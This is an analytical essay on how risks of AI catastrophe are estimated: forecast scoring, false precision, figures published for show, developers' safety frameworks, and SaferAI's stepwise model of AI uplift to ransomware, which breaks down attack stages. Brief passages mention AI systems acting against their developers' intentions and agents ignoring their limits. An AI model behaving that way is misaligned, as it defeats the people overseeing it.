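A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings, and that AI extinction is about as different from the events forecasters have successfully predicted. Checking forecasts of AI extinction against the outcome could also take decades. Reciprocal scoring partly addresses this delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 tournament used it. But where evidence is scarce, Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to settle on a number that everyone already knows, such as the tournament's published median.

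They also claim that scoring cannot identify people who overestimate very small probabilities. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F reports each one exactly, while G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better average logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, the number is on the order of a trillion.

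Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two disagree only when the true probability p is below ε, and F's expected advantage on such a question, under the logarithmic score, is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, the advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per question. Luck swamps it. The logarithmic score on a single question has a variance of 0.25, so if each forecaster answers N separate questions, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). F has a 95% chance of leading when the expected advantage equals 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

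N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about 0.039, so N is about 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor used only orders of magnitude, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, and the fuller calculation slightly strengthens their point.

Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions, however. A surprise that costs F points then costs G points too, and wherever their forecasts agree their scores are identical. Only the variance of the difference between their scores matters, and under the logarithmic score that is about ε²/4 per question, 10,000 times smaller than 0.25:

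N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

| Scoring rule | Narayanan and Kapoor's figure | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

In every 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. G gives each of them a 1% chance and so expects ten of the events, but only about five happen. The 95% chance that F leads after 108,000 questions assumes a normal distribution, which is less accurate with so few events. Counting the possible outcomes directly gives about 93%, which barely affects the comparison with billions.

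Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable". An organizer could ask both forecasters only about the 1,000 rare events and drop the other 99,000 questions. Asking 1,000 questions is feasible, though it is more than twice the 380 that Friedman and colleagues had.

The test gets harder as the probabilities shrink. It needs about 11/ε rare-event questions, so detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000 would take about 108,000 questions, all about events less likely than that. The thought experiment also assumes that F is infallible, and real forecasters who differ less neatly would be harder to tell apart. Most importantly, a good record on rare power failures or coups would be evidence about more power failures and coups. Whether it is also evidence about AI extinction depends on how similar the events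 are. The track-record argument therefore relies on the missing reference class and doesn't need the claim about billions of forecasts.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of human extinction from AI are biased upward. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people in the AI safety community can signal commitment to the cause by stating a high p(doom). Some forecasters belong to groups that already worry about extinction. Little evidence arrives to change anyone's mind, so people's initial beliefs persist.

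The blogger titotal describes how modesty can also lead to high estimates. In titotal's example, a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption within 50 years. The friend says that 99% confidence in no eruption would be arrogant and settles on 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, or 0.007%. But titotal also lists biases that lower estimates, such as expecting the future to resemble the present and wanting to avoid distressing information.

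Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses 0.01 points on average, compared with an exact forecast. One who says one in a million when the true probability is 1% loses about 0.08, and anyone who says zero about an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the range.

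Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Under a proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is the mean, about 5%. This looks too high to anyone who expected the geometric mean, about 0.3%, but it is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs. In 1,000 such cases, about 500 would have a 10% risk and produce about 50 disasters, while the other 500 would produce almost none. The main weakness of the 5% estimate is that it depends almost entirely on the 10% possibility, for which the forecaster may have no good grounds.

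Narayanan and Kapoor decline to examine reasons why forecasts might be too low. They say the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI, so the errors to look for are overestimates. That may be a fair rule for political argument, but it doesn't help establish how large the risk is.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Readers of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. The objection is valid up to a point, since leaving developers alone also implies a view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One commenter asked why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is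 high.

The Metaculus product manager who replied to the essay defended the forecasts by arguing that changes in a forecast carry information even if its level is doubtful. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They gave 45% on January 28 and 70% by February 11, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides, and Russia invaded on February 24. But that question was precisely defined and resolved within months, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. Extinction estimates might shift because of a new argument or a change of mood, and no later event would show which was the cause.

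The same reply gives a hypothetical example of two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. The second expects such an attack and would barely change their estimate. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. This kind of arithmetic check can show that beliefs are inconsistent, which is harder to do with words such as "negligible", but it can't show that consistent beliefs are true.

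### The figures of September 2026

Hubinger gave little explanation for his estimate of more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers intend. The lack of a plan is a reason for concern, but he did not explain how he got from it to 10%. The Irish Times soon changed the deadline to 2030, and L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, attributed the figure to Coxon instead. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

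Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that an estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The columnist Harford quoted this in the Financial Times on September 23 and agreed with the caveat. He noted that Tetlock's usual test of a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, is unsatisfactory if the outcome is everyone's death. Harford also thinks that people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that came true. Harford wonders whether people trade p(doom) estimates to start a serious discussion of AI or to avoid one. He may be right about motives, but an estimate made to attract attention could still be accurate.

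Harford is more hopeful about a project that Tetlock has joined, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced it on September 11. The forecasts come from AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute repeats the exercise weekly. The headline figure is the median of the models' forecasts. The table compares it with LEAP's median expert forecasts for roughly the same event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people.

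| Forecasters | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Unspecified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models | Unspecified | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra. When Harford wrote, twelve days after the launch, the median was below 5%, though the risk had probably not fallen much in that time. Even Astra's forecast is below Hubinger's figure, which is for a worse outcome and a much earlier date.

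Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to the models too. The models' forecasts vary far less than those of the people in the 2022 tournament, but the models can all find the same published estimates online, so their agreement may partly be the convergence on familiar numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor feared from people. The institute says that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark, but that result comes from questions whose outcomes can be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that researchers do not yet know how well such skill carries over to unusual questions. About a year before the ForecastBench result, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AIRO uses conditional questions to estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than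 expected, and under that assumption the models' forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

The project's forecasts of smaller losses may be more useful. AIRO asks about several levels of harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, from about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. AI models can answer hundreds of these questions every week, some with deadlines only six months away. Researchers will therefore be able to check the models' record and collect the 1,000 rare-event questions needed to expose a forecaster like G.

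Harford thinks the smaller losses might well tell us something about the larger ones, and they could if large disasters grow out of the same weaknesses as small ones, such as unpatched software or agents that ignore their limits. But a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is 800,000 times a thousand deaths. The terrorism data covered a factor of about a thousand, and even 13,000 recorded attacks were not enough to support extrapolating beyond that range.

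## False precision and numbers made for show

AIRO's forecast of 12.3% for 2100 has three digits, yet its four models' estimates for the same catastrophe by 2050 differed by a factor of five. The last digit comes from the arithmetic of combining forecasts, and no one could justify choosing 12.3% over 12.4%. Critics call this false precision, but they often use the term for any number they distrust, including numbers that are merely wrong or uncertain.

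### What makes precision false

An estimate is falsely precise when readers would infer a narrower range from it than the evidence supports. By the usual rounding convention, "3.7%" means something between 3.65% and 3.75%, even if the writer gives no range. That figure is falsely precise if a competent person who had seen the evidence could still defend a value outside that range.

Error is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Someone who guesses 3.7% without evidence is falsely precise even if the guess turns out to be right. Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction, like a scale that always reads two kilograms heavy. Honest imprecision means stating a range as wide as the evidence leaves open. Such a range can still miss the truth, as about one in ten well-calibrated 90% intervals should.

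The definition of false precision needs some care with one-off events, because a Bayesian could claim that "3.7%" reports her degree of belief exactly. But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election in a country she knows nothing about, but one new opinion poll could move the second figure a long way.

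When a figure expresses a belief, its range is how far it would move if the same person answered again, if an equally informed person answered, or if modest new evidence arrived. The Samotsvety forecaster whose estimates varied between 0.2% and 20% had a hundredfold range. Asteroid estimates move much less. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls such estimates "point-identified", a term from econometrics meaning that the data narrow the estimate to a point whatever the analyst believed at first.

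Suppose an assessor's evidence is consistent with a 1% to 10% chance that a model contributes to some disaster in the next year. She could report this in four ways.

| Statement | What a reader might infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "3.7%" | 3.65% to 3.75% | Falsely precise, with a range 90 times too narrow |
| "About 4%" | Perhaps 3% to 5% | Falsely precise, but much less so |
| "1% to 10%" | 1% to 10% | Honestly imprecise |
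| "Unlikely" | Anything from almost zero to nearly half | Vague |

If the assessor had 1,000 comparable cases, 37 of which ended in disaster, the 90% interval would run from about 2.7% to 4.7%, and "about 4%" would be a fair summary. She would need roughly 390,000 cases to justify the decimal in "3.7%". She should still keep the extra digits while calculating, because rounding early adds errors, and round only when she reports the result.

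An estimate of "1% to 10%" shows a tenfold uncertainty and is more useful than "unlikely", which avoids false precision only by being vague. The $2 billion delay is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.4%, so the range is enough to justify the delay, but the word "unlikely" doesn't establish whether the probability is above that threshold.

An estimator can recognize false precision and still publish a precise figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, Bates calculated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, then warned that such averages mislead when the uncertainty in the inputs spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred the much weaker claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, but 1.6% is easier to quote.

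### Ranges that are too narrow

Adding a range to an estimate doesn't guarantee that it reflects the real uncertainty, because people tend to be overconfident. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

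The officials answered the survey quickly, so the results measure intuition rather than careful analysis. They judged statements rather than intervals, but an interval amounts to a statement that the true value lies between two limits. If the officials' 90% intervals were no more accurate than their other 90% judgments, more than four in ten would not contain the true value.

Participants were similarly overconfident when they used terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" instead of numbers, as they did in a random subset of about 12,700 answers. Nearly all of them, 96%, would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, which suggests that an organization could improve its ranges with little effort if it checked them.

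### Why numbers persuade

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people have a strong bias toward treating quantified risks as more valid than qualitative ones. They argue that because probabilities usually come from some grounded method, as an insurer's do, readers assume that an extinction estimate does too. US intelligence agencies had the same worry in 2007, when they declined to give numerical ratings in a National Intelligence Estimate because the numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend".

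In a study of 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online respondents, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that people who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. These results run against the worry that numbers create an illusion of rigor, which could make people back a proposed action more readily, react more strongly to the analysts' judgment, or see less need for further information.

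Using numbers did make respondents more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were already inaccurate. The later survey of officials found no meaningful difference between numbers and words, so this effect may depend on the questions or the participants. Both studies concerned national security, where numbers are unusual and readers may be wary of them. The studies weaken the claim that numbers make decision-makers complacent, but they don't show that readers can spot a probability with no method behind it.

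Readers can also accept a number without grasping its size. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers turn back into vague fears. If they are right, the numbers make the fears seem more authoritative without adding information.

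People then drop the caveats when they repeat an estimate. A percentage fits in a headline, but the event, period, conditions and range each need a clause. Reporters left out Hubinger's deadline, just as the WASH-1400 summary had left out the report's margins of error.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes a newer way for the spread in estimates to disappear. Kauk asked 241 language models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey.

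| Respondents | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |
| Language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Someone who asked several chatbots the question would get roughly the same figure each time and might mistake the agreement for confirmation. Kauk thinks the models plausibly average what people have written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The newest models agreed more closely than the older ones. Kauk used one English prompt and could not separate the influence of published polls from that of the developers' training choices. Whatever the cause, the range from 3.5% to 15.8% measures how much the models differ from one another. Anyone who used it as the range of uncertainty about the risk would be far too confident.

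### Numbers as a defense

Institutions also use numbers to protect themselves. In *Trust in Numbers*, a history of calculation in public life, Porter argues that officials adopted numbers less because they believed in them than because outsiders distrusted official judgment. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Its engineers had definite ideas about where such projects belonged, and they relied on political negotiation to get them built. When spending grew in the 1930s and rivals attacked their choices, the engineers replied that those choices were all a matter of calculation.

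A 1936 law required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined the figures closely. Electric utilities and railroads, which resented public competition, examined them more carefully. According to Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, they came to hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They seldom won, but the Corps could no longer rely on its own discretion.

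Another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, was a more serious opponent. Both agencies wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive required the choice to depend on whether irrigation or flood control brought more benefit. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another such dispute.

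The engineers had adopted calculation to protect themselves, and their opponents then held them to it. People who publish a number for show can therefore end up bound by it. Porter explains that some experts escape this pressure because society lets members of elite professions use discretion. Regulators forced weaker professions, such as American accounting, to adopt fixed rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that leading physicists depend heavily on knowing whose work to trust. AI developers face regulators and critics who don't trust them in this way, which gives them a reason to publish figures whether or not they have good ones.

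### Tests for a published figure

Quantification for show means presenting a number for its authority when it played no real part in the decision. This can happen without false precision, as when a company announces an honest "1% to 10%" a week after irrevocably releasing a model. Conversely, a regulator could use a falsely precise "3.7%" to make a real choice. A reader can check for both faults by asking the publisher five questions.

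| Test | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did you make the estimate before the decision? | The figure first appears in the announcement |
| Consequence | What value would have changed your decision? | No value would have |
| Interest | Who chose the event, unit and method? | The people who gain from a low or high figure |
| Reproduction | Could an outsider get a similar result from your inputs? | You keep the inputs or method secret |
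| Fineness | How far could the figure move on the same evidence? | The range is missing or much narrower than that |

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes a calculation made early enough to affect whether the atomic bomb was tested. In 1942, physicists working on the bomb wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found they could not. The first test took place three years later.

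The break-even probability lets a developer apply the consequence test in advance. A developer that estimates a 0.1% chance of the $1 trillion loss is using its estimate if it would have delayed release at 0.5%, but it doesn't need an estimate if it would release at any figure.

The Kings River dispute shows why an assessor's interests matter even when a number decides something. In AI, Gasiola and colleagues note that assessors can build probability into a risk estimate in many ways, depending on how optimistic or pessimistic they wish to be. When a company gives a risk per conversation, an outsider can sometimes expose that choice by recalculating the risk per year.

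Reproducibility is the hardest test for estimates of AI catastrophe. In a conversation in *The Greatest Number* (Porter and Florin), Porter explains that people expect an objective measurement to come out the same whichever expert makes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that p(doom) has no standard method of calculation, so nobody can repeat anyone else's estimate, and each figure is an opinion, though it may still be worth hearing. Hubinger's "more than 10%" fails this test, but it wasn't falsely precise, and he didn't attach it to any decision that it could have made look more rigorous. Readers can treat it as an informed insider's opinion.

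Failing one test doesn't prove that a figure is for show. A company may check its intuition by calculating a figure after a decision, and most people who know enough to make an estimate have some stake in the result. A company that fails on both timing and consequence has little defense, because its figure came too late to affect the decision and would not have changed it if it had come earlier.

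### Assurances in words

Companies can avoid these questions by publishing no numbers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that five AI developers did this. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They reviewed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None described a process for producing probabilities or gave a figure for the risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with a framework that allowed it to continue developing a model still rated "high" risk after safeguards, but it attached no probability to "high".

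Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks imply more confidence than the companies can justify. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed "a substantial amount of risk". The same document left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues say that a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding does not. They also object that the companies treat test results as if they showed everything a model can do. For example, Google DeepMind's framework applied safeguards to models "reaching" a dangerous level of capability, where the reviewers would have written "assessed as reaching" it.

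The five tests also apply to Anthropic's promise. The company said it would make its case while assessing a model, which is early enough to matter. But it did not say what finding would make the case fail, it would judge the case itself, and an outsider who tried to repeat the exercise would have to guess what "substantial" meant. The promise also has the same problem with fineness as "3.7%". It commits Anthropic to claiming that no important threat is missing, although the evidence can show only that the company's staff haven't thought of one.

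*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports part of this criticism. It scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and 10% on whether it stated it at least partly in numbers. The developer earned the 10% by mentioning that it intends to quantify risks. That score is itself a judgment expressed as a number, and another grader might have given 5% or 20%.

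A company may give no number because its staff agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no sound basis for an estimate exists, so a missing number does not show overconfidence. Collman and colleagues answer that an order-of-magnitude guess is still "far more informative than a shrug", because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 0.2% chance. Those risks do call for different action, but a guess helps only if the guesser can tell them apart. The reviewers also expect honest figures to be high enough to discredit further development, so they, like the companies, have a stake in the result. They ask for an explanation of every figure, which would let readers check for bias on either side.

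### Whether to drop the number

Narayanan and Kapoor would like officials to "cut the charade of quantification" for extinction. They prefer the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, which was blunt and used no probabilities, though they reject its message. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes a similar approach, describing routes to catastrophe but declining to estimate the chance of extinction. It writes the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as one quantity minus another, but warns that neither has an agreed measure, which could keep readers from mistaking the subtraction for a measurement.

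Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters only to include the process and evidence behind each forecast, and they advise policymakers to ignore bare averages from surveys of researchers. Collman and colleagues also want explanations, but they would have the companies publish the number even if the grounds for it are weak, and revise it later.

Lohn would keep numbers but use more than one for each estimate. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn writes this as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for certainty that a star will come up, certainty that it won't, and ignorance about the three unseen sides. An expert's 25% chance of AI extinction could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which represents full knowledge of the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which represents almost none. Both fit the 25% estimate because the case for extinction is a third as strong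 as the case against.

This exposes ignorance that a single percentage hides. But an expert who can't justify one number may struggle to justify three, and few people could justify choosing 0.996 over 0.95. Lohn's simpler proposal avoids that problem by having policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Replacing a number with words removes false precision but fixes little else. Officials were as overconfident when they used words as when they used percentages, and a company that has already made its decision can write a verbal assurance as easily as a figure. The better rule is to keep a number if its publisher can give a range and a source, and otherwise to label it a personal opinion.

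Giving a range and sources for an estimate doesn't show whether anyone used it. To show that, a company would have to record the estimate, its date, the value that would have changed its plan, and what it then did. If twenty releases went ahead on schedule, the record would show whether the estimates were all well below the break-even probability or whether nobody had set one. An outside auditor would need to hold the dated entries, since the company could otherwise write them afterwards. If the range includes the break-even probability, as 0.2% to 20% includes 0.4%, the estimate can't settle the decision, and the company should record who made the decision and why.

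## Estimates built from steps and estimates given whole

A company can get a numerical estimate, with a range and a source, from specialists in two ways. It can ask them directly for the total, such as the damage criminals would do in a year with a new AI model. Or it can break the total into smaller quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage from one attack, ask about each, and multiply the answers. Researchers disagree about which method gives better estimates.

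SaferAI builds its estimates from steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, which have more past cases than most AI risks. A panel of human experts assessed only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company.

### SaferAI's ransomware model

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. The researchers sorted attacks by attacker, target and technique, then kept combinations that were realistic, common, or likely to get worse with AI. In the ransomware scenario, the attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They break into a company through its internet-facing software, lock its files, steal its data and demand payment.

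The researchers then write the expected damage as a product:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers divide the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. It lists 14 objectives, such as getting into a network and spreading from one machine to others. They generally include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack.

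The third step is a baseline, an estimate of every factor for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI. It draws on crime statistics, case studies, and reports from police and security companies. An outside expert reviews it. In an invented example, 50 groups might each make 40 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million in damage per success, for a total of 50 × 40 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $40 million a year. The 2% might be the product of success rates of 25%, 50%, 40% and 40% at four stages of an attack.

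Next, the researchers needed a measurable sign of what an AI model can do. They examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that reward people for reporting them. The researchers paired each factor with one benchmark and ranked that benchmark's tasks by difficulty. They used the hardest task a model can solve as the measure of its ability.

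In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability. A typical question is how likely a particular attacker is to succeed at one stage of an attack on a particular target if the attacker's model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They answered alone, discussed their differences in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round to answer every question. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

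The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each answer. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of expected yearly damage. This distribution shows how uncertain the expected damage is, not how much damage varies from year to year. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues say they want to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model passes a certain benchmark score.

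### What the experts and the language model estimated

SaferAI compared a baseline without useful AI to two higher levels of AI ability. The first matched the best agents of late 2025, which could solve about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, and the second was a hypothetical agent that could solve every task in both. For the ransomware scenario, the experts' damage estimates and their uncertainty both rose at each level. Murray and colleagues present the total damage mainly as multiples of the baseline and warn readers not to treat the results as a forecast. The mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so it depended heavily on a minority of very large ones.

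The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some answers looked careless. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of ability. If experts took disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong, those far from the group's average should have given wider ranges. Some did, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another.

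Repeating this process for the other eight scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. The researchers checked it against the human panel on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities differed from the human estimates by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, if the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage per attack were all 70% too low, its total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's.

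Estimated damage rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. It fell partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead or slow down some skilled attackers. The language model also often replaced baselines that had a long upper tail with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the mean. For example, if nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. If an estimator then predicts that AI will raise the cost to $2 million, give or take half a million, the average falls by two-thirds, although the typical attack now costs twice as much.

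Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions without further validation. They have not yet tested the models against records of real attacks. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve, both of which could make the estimates too high. But their nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so even accurate estimates would leave out some of the damage.

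The researchers think the results are more useful for comparisons. In the ransomware scenario without AI, attackers failed more often at gaining higher permissions on a machine than at spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, they failed more often at spreading. A company could use this comparison when deciding which defenses to strengthen, without relying on a dollar figure, though it comes from the same experts' guesses.

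The calculation can also show why the total rose. Suppose AI changes the invented example to 60 groups, 60 attempts each, a 4% success rate and $1.2 million per success. Damage rises from $40 million to about $173 million. SaferAI divides the increase among the factors on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. On this scale, the higher success rate accounts for 47% of the increase, extra attempts for 28%, and extra groups and greater damage per success for about 12% each. In SaferAI's own results, no single factor explained most of the change in every scenario.

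### How errors combine

When several uncertain factors are multiplied, their product is more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose a model has six factors, and an expert is 90% confident that each true value is within a factor of three of her estimate, so that an estimate of 60 means 20 to 180. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Six equal errors then combine to √6 times the size of one, about 2.45 times, and the 90% interval for the product extends in each direction by a factor of

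3^√6 ≈ 15

For an estimate of $40 million, the interval runs from about $2.7 million to $590 million. If the errors all move together, nothing cancels, and the factor becomes

3⁶ = 729

The interval now runs from about $55,000 to $29 billion, though the expert is no less sure about any single factor.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these cases. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the factor is 3^√(6 + 30ρ). The table also gives the ratio of the mean to the median, assuming each factor is lognormal, a common choice for positive quantities with a long upper tail.

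| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the product, either way | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15-fold | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 45-fold | 15 |
| 0.5 | 154-fold | 108 |
| 1 | 729-fold | 3,100 |

Expected harm is a mean, so correlation changes it as well as the range. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 almost quadruples the expected harm without changing any of the best guesses. The bottom row is an extreme case, partly because real probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Errors can also offset one another. Someone who counts too many crude, hopeless attacks may overestimate the number of attempts and underestimate the success rate, which makes the product more accurate than either factor.

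Building an estimate from steps therefore helps only if people are considerably better at answering the small questions than the large one. Suppose an expert can estimate the total to within a factor of ten. To match that by multiplying six smaller estimates, the expert would have to get each one to within a factor of about 2.6 if the errors are independent, or about 1.5 if they move together.

SaferAI assumes that the factors are independent but limits the effect in two ways. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one. Each simulation run also draws all its factors from the same expert's answers, so an expert's general pessimism carries through the run. The draws within one expert's answers are still independent, so a run can combine a high value for AI's help in writing malware with a low one for its help in evading detection.

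Those two abilities probably improve together, which is why Jackson and colleagues write that the assumption of independence "is rarely justified". Without that assumption, experts who already struggle to estimate a success rate would also have to estimate correlations. Five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors, as in the ransomware scenario, have 45. Poor estimates could do more harm than leaving the correlations out. Many participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that current data justified more detail, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy.

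### Fabien Roger's objections

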